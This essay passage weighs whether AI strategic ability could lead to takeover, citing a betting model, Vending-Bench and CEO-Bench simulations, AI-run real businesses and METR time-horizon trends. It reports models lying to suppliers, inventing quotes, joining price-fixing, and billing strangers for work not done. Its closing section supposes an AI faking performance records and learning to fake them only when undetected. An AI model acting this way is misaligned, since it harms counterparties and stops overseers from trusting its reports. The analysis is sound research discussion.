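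The table also contains some evidence for the opposite view. Among chief executives, scores rise with the size of the company, as one would expect if ability mattered more for bigger decisions. Barak and Edelman acknowledge that companies might do better with cleverer chief executives, but find it implausible that companies aren't already hiring them, given how much they pay. High pay could also mean that a slightly better chief executive is worth a great deal to a large company. Differences among people are also weak evidence of how a system with abilities far outside the human range would perform.

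### Resources and chaos

Even a much better strategist can lose from a bad enough starting position. In *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel imagines an AI a hundred times smarter than people at every kind of problem they solve. If it has to play chess with only its king and pawns, a mediocre player with a full set of pieces will beat it. Hoel also expects that a great human player with a 30-second head start would consistently beat it at the computer strategy game StarCraft.

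Hoel then imagines a game called Conquer the World, in which one agent starts with almost nothing and has to defeat every nation. He compares this to a StarCraft game in which the AI has a single worker and humanity's bases cover the map. He argues that no strategy wins such a game consistently, because the resources are too unequal and events are too chaotic to predict.

Chaos theory makes the second part of this argument more precise. Suppose the error in a forecast doubles every two days. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, the time the error takes to double ten times. Another thousandfold improvement would add at most another 20 days, and quantum physics limits how accurate any measurement can be. For some questions, then, no amount of intelligence can extend a forecast past a certain point. If human brains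 amplify tiny disturbances in the same way, even a superintelligence might be unable to predict how a particular person will respond to an attempt at manipulation.

The ceiling applies only to particular predictions about a system. Nobody can forecast the weather on a given day next year, but it is easy to forecast that January in Stockholm will be colder than July. Companies and economies, unlike the weather, can also accumulate things. A firm with money, customers and technology usually still has much of them a year later, even if the details of that year were unpredictable.

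Twenty extra days of foresight can also be valuable. If a firm sees a shortage coming three weeks before its rivals do, it can buy up the supplies they will need.

### Steering without predicting

A pinball player can't predict where the ball will be after a dozen bounces, but an expert can keep it in play for a long time by watching it, correcting its course with the flippers and avoiding shots that would send it out of control. Hoel asked how an AI could conquer the world if it couldn't predict next week's weather. One reader replied, similarly, that the AI doesn't need to predict the weather if its plan will work in any weather.

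An AI that lost its access to information or its means of acting could no longer steer events, just as a pinball player can't steer a ball they can't see or reach with the flippers. Other people in a strategic situation are also trying to steer events their way. They can correct for an AI's interference without being as intelligent as it is, provided that they notice it in time and still have the means to respond.

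*Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* adds that the smarter an AI is, the harder it should be for outsiders to predict what it will do, and the easier to predict that it will reach its goal. For example, a person playing against the chess program Stockfish can't predict its moves without being as good at chess as Stockfish, but can easily predict that it will win.

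The comparison works because Stockfish starts with the same pieces as its opponent and has a long record of winning. If it had only its king and pawns, the same observer would expect it to lose. So the question is how large a skill advantage is needed to make up for a given disadvantage in resources.

### A series of small bets

A simple model puts numbers on this. Two players bet one unit at a time until one of them has everything. The better player wins each bet with probability 0.52, so the other wins with probability 0.48. If the better player starts with *i* of the *N* units in the game, the chance of ending up with all of them is

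(1 − rⁱ) ÷ (1 − rᴺ), where r = 0.48 ÷ 0.52

Larger stakes mean fewer bets, which changes the result:

| Better player starts with | Opponent starts with | Stake per bet | Chance that the better player takes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 1 | 83% |
| 20 | 20 | 5 | 58% |
| 20 | 20 | 20 | 52% |
| 8 | 32 | 1 | 49% |
| 5 | 35 | 1 | 34% |
| 5 | 35 | 5 | 16% |

The first row supports the fear of a strategic AI. Each bet is almost a coin toss, and over 100 bets the better player would still lose more bets than they won about 31% of the time. But when both players start with the same amount, the better player ruins the opponent five times in six, after an average of about 330 bets. A long contest helps the better player, even though nobody can predict how it will go, because a small edge has more chances to add up.

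The model also supports Hoel. If the better player starts with 5 units against 35, the same edge gives them only a 34% chance of winning. An equally skilled player in that position would have a much lower chance, 12.5%. But to have an even chance overall, the better player would need to win about 53.4% of the bets. The richer player can also raise the stakes. If each bet is for five units, the better player's chance falls to 16%, because there are fewer bets for skill to affect.

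Barak and Edelman's argument is about the size of the edge. If good AI advisers reduce it from 52% to 50.5%, the better player's chance of winning from an equal start falls from 83% to 60%.

Real contests differ from the model in ways that could help either side. The weaker player may learn from lost bets or find allies. The better player may be able to earn money elsewhere before challenging anyone, and can refuse large bets. There may also be more than one challenger. A player with one unit and a 52% chance of winning each bet has about a 7.7% chance of beating an opponent with a thousand units. If nine such players tried in turn, and the opponent recovered its losses each time but learned nothing, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 51%.

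### Simulated businesses

Barak and Edelman wrote before language models could run anything for long. Researchers have since had language models run simulated companies, which shows how the models perform over long horizons.

In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model ran a vending machine by ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Each task was simple, but results varied widely between runs, and models that went off course seldom recovered. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* added suppliers who overcharge or go out of business, and customers who demand refunds. A model starts with $500 and has a simulated year to earn as much as it can. By September 2026 the leader, GPT-6 Astra, averaged $15,515 over five runs, and the best score had risen by about $822 a month.

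A year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. If each message had a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, practically no run would finish. For half of the 3,000-message runs to finish, that chance would have to be about one in 4,300. Either the best models now make fatal mistakes very rarely or, more plausibly, they can usually recover from a mistake in this kind of business. Either way, the exponential decline is much slower here than in the calculation with 0.99.

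The models are still far from the best possible result. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites an Andon Labs estimate that a good human strategy could make about $63,000 a year, four times Astra's score. Andon Labs calculated this figure without testing human players, and assumed that a good negotiator could get suppliers to halve their prices. If the estimate is roughly right, unpredictability isn't what holds the models back.

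Andon Labs also has models compete at the same location, which makes the business more strategic. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives the average balances of three models both ways:

| Model | Alone | In competition |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol, the strongest model, finished 56% ahead of Opus when they ran separate businesses and 30% ahead when they competed. It won three of the four games. That is a small sample, and no human took part, but the reduced lead fits a moderate version of Barak and Edelman's claim better than a strong one.

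Some of the earnings came from deception. In one run, Opus told a new supplier that its old distributor had charged about a fifth less than it really had. In another, a supplier matched a quote that Opus had invented. According to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*, the earlier Opus 5 joined price-fixing schemes and broke 11 truces with its rivals in a July competition. Such tactics may earn less in a real town, where suppliers talk to each other and remember past dealings.

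### Running a start-up for 500 days

*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) criticises Vending-Bench because another language model plays the suppliers and may accept promises that no real supplier would. Its own simulation relies almost entirely on fixed rules. A model runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. It sets prices, advertises, funds research and negotiates with large clients. There are 26 groups of potential customers, and the model has to infer their budgets and tastes from sales records, complaints and social media. Competitors quickly match product improvements that benefit every group, but are slower to copy those aimed at a particular one.

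Most of the models went bankrupt. Only Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 ended their best runs with more money than they started with, and none of the three made a profit consistently. Opus 4.8 experimented widely at first, but became passive once it had built up cash reserves and later lost all its customers. Fable 5 had fewer customers but kept adjusting its strategy until late in the run. Its best run ended with $47.1 million, according to early results reported in 金融界's *AI老板500天模拟经营* (2026).

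Chen and colleagues also ran a program with fixed rules and no language model. It beat every model they tested, though stronger models have come out since. Because a better strategy than the models' existed, those models had not reached a limit set by the unpredictability of the market. The result also seems to support Barak and Edelman's prediction that simple rules will do as well as sophisticated reasoning over long horizons. But if the rules drew on knowledge of how the simulator works, the result is little evidence of how simple rules would do in a real market.

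A separate test with the same name examines single decisions. In *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026), five models had to divide a company's resources after hearing from four advisers with conflicting views. They nearly always produced workable plans, but the more a model engaged with the conflicting advice, the more cautious its plan became. Sticking to the previous course helped in ambiguous situations and hurt when conditions had reversed. Human managers are known to have these failings too, but the test included none for comparison.

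### Real businesses

Results with real customers have been worse, with one exception. Andon Labs has run an AI-operated vending machine in Anthropic's San Francisco office since about mid-2025. A year later, Andon co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that he didn't think humans could do much better. But Petersson sells this technology, and an office vending machine has no nearby competitor.

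An earlier vending agent did worse against people who were trying to beat it. *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (Slashdot, 2026) describes how *Wall Street Journal* reporters manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, which bankrupted it. The San Francisco store was losing money fast and had no customers when a reporter visited in September 2026.

In two short experiments, models had to start businesses from scratch. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each got $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. None earned anything. Qwen 3.8 billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it had not done, and Muse spent more than 40 consecutive hours "sleeping".

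Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* used newer models. As Faisal (2026) explains in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, each of three models founded five businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours from November 30, without human help:

| Model | Total sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

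All 15 lost money, and Astra came first mainly because it spent the least. This is evidence that the best public models can't yet reliably find customers within three days, but not about long-range strategy, because few human founders would make a profit that quickly either, and neither experiment included any for comparison. A test of a chief executive would have to last years, so it would have the same delay as scoring long-range forecasts.

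### Longer tasks

The best evidence of progress at long tasks comes from software. The evaluator METR measures a model's "50% time horizon", the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives GPT-5's horizon in August 2025 as 2 hours 17 minutes, up from 1 hour 32 minutes for the earlier model o3. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models had reached about a working week by November 2026.

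The growth has also accelerated. ryan_greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, estimated that the horizon had historically doubled about every 210 days, but about every 135 days in 2025. By late 2026 it was doubling about every 110 days. If this continued, the horizon would grow from a week to a 50-week working year in less than two years.

But equal multiples of task length do not mean equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take a person two minutes were nearly as hard for AI as tasks that take half an hour, so going from 3 to 30 minutes was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with each doubling of task length. In METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment,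 Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

A week of programming is also very different from a week of running a company, because a program either passes its tests or fails, and no competitor is trying to break it. Faisal notes that the models still fell short of people on open-ended work that requires judgement. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) similarly found that none of six models met the standard that the research organisation Epoch AI expects of its employees. The growth in task length is therefore strong evidence against a fixed limit on how long AI can work towards a goal that others can check, but weaker evidence about strategy, where it is hard to check whether a decision was good.

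### Danger without superior planning

Barak and Edelman argue that people could lose control to AI only if systems with long-term goals were much more powerful than people who use AI for short-term tasks. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* agrees that strategy is decisive, but predicts that AI will not threaten humanity's existence until it matches people at strategic action, and probably will soon afterwards. Strategic action here includes persuasion, building coalitions and planning over years. One commenter replied that such an AI would have only a limited advantage at first, because people would be using AI too.

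People might also give up control to an AI that is no better at strategy than they are. Another reader of Hoel's essay thought this more likely than conquest, because the temptation to leave decisions to AI could become irresistible. The savings alone might be enough to persuade companies. A simulated year of Vending-Bench with GPT-6 Sol costs about $104 in fees, so even an AI that was only as good as an average manager could replace many of them. If such systems ran most companies, they would already have the resources that Hoel's lone agent lacks.

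Barak and Edelman would answer that systems trained on short tasks have no reason to pursue long-term goals of their own. They point out that GPT-3 did not repeat one word endlessly, although this would have made the later words very easy to predict. Its training rewarded each prediction separately, so it never learned to accept a worse prediction now for better ones later.

However, training can accidentally reward long-term thinking. Suppose an AI writes software for a company and sometimes fakes the records that its managers use to judge it. Months later, the managers discover some of the faked records and train the system not to produce them. This may make the system honest, or it may teach it to fake records only when nobody will ever find out. In the second case, the system would have learned to consider the distant future, although its developers only wanted good software. It could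 do serious harm without planning any further ahead than the people who check its work.
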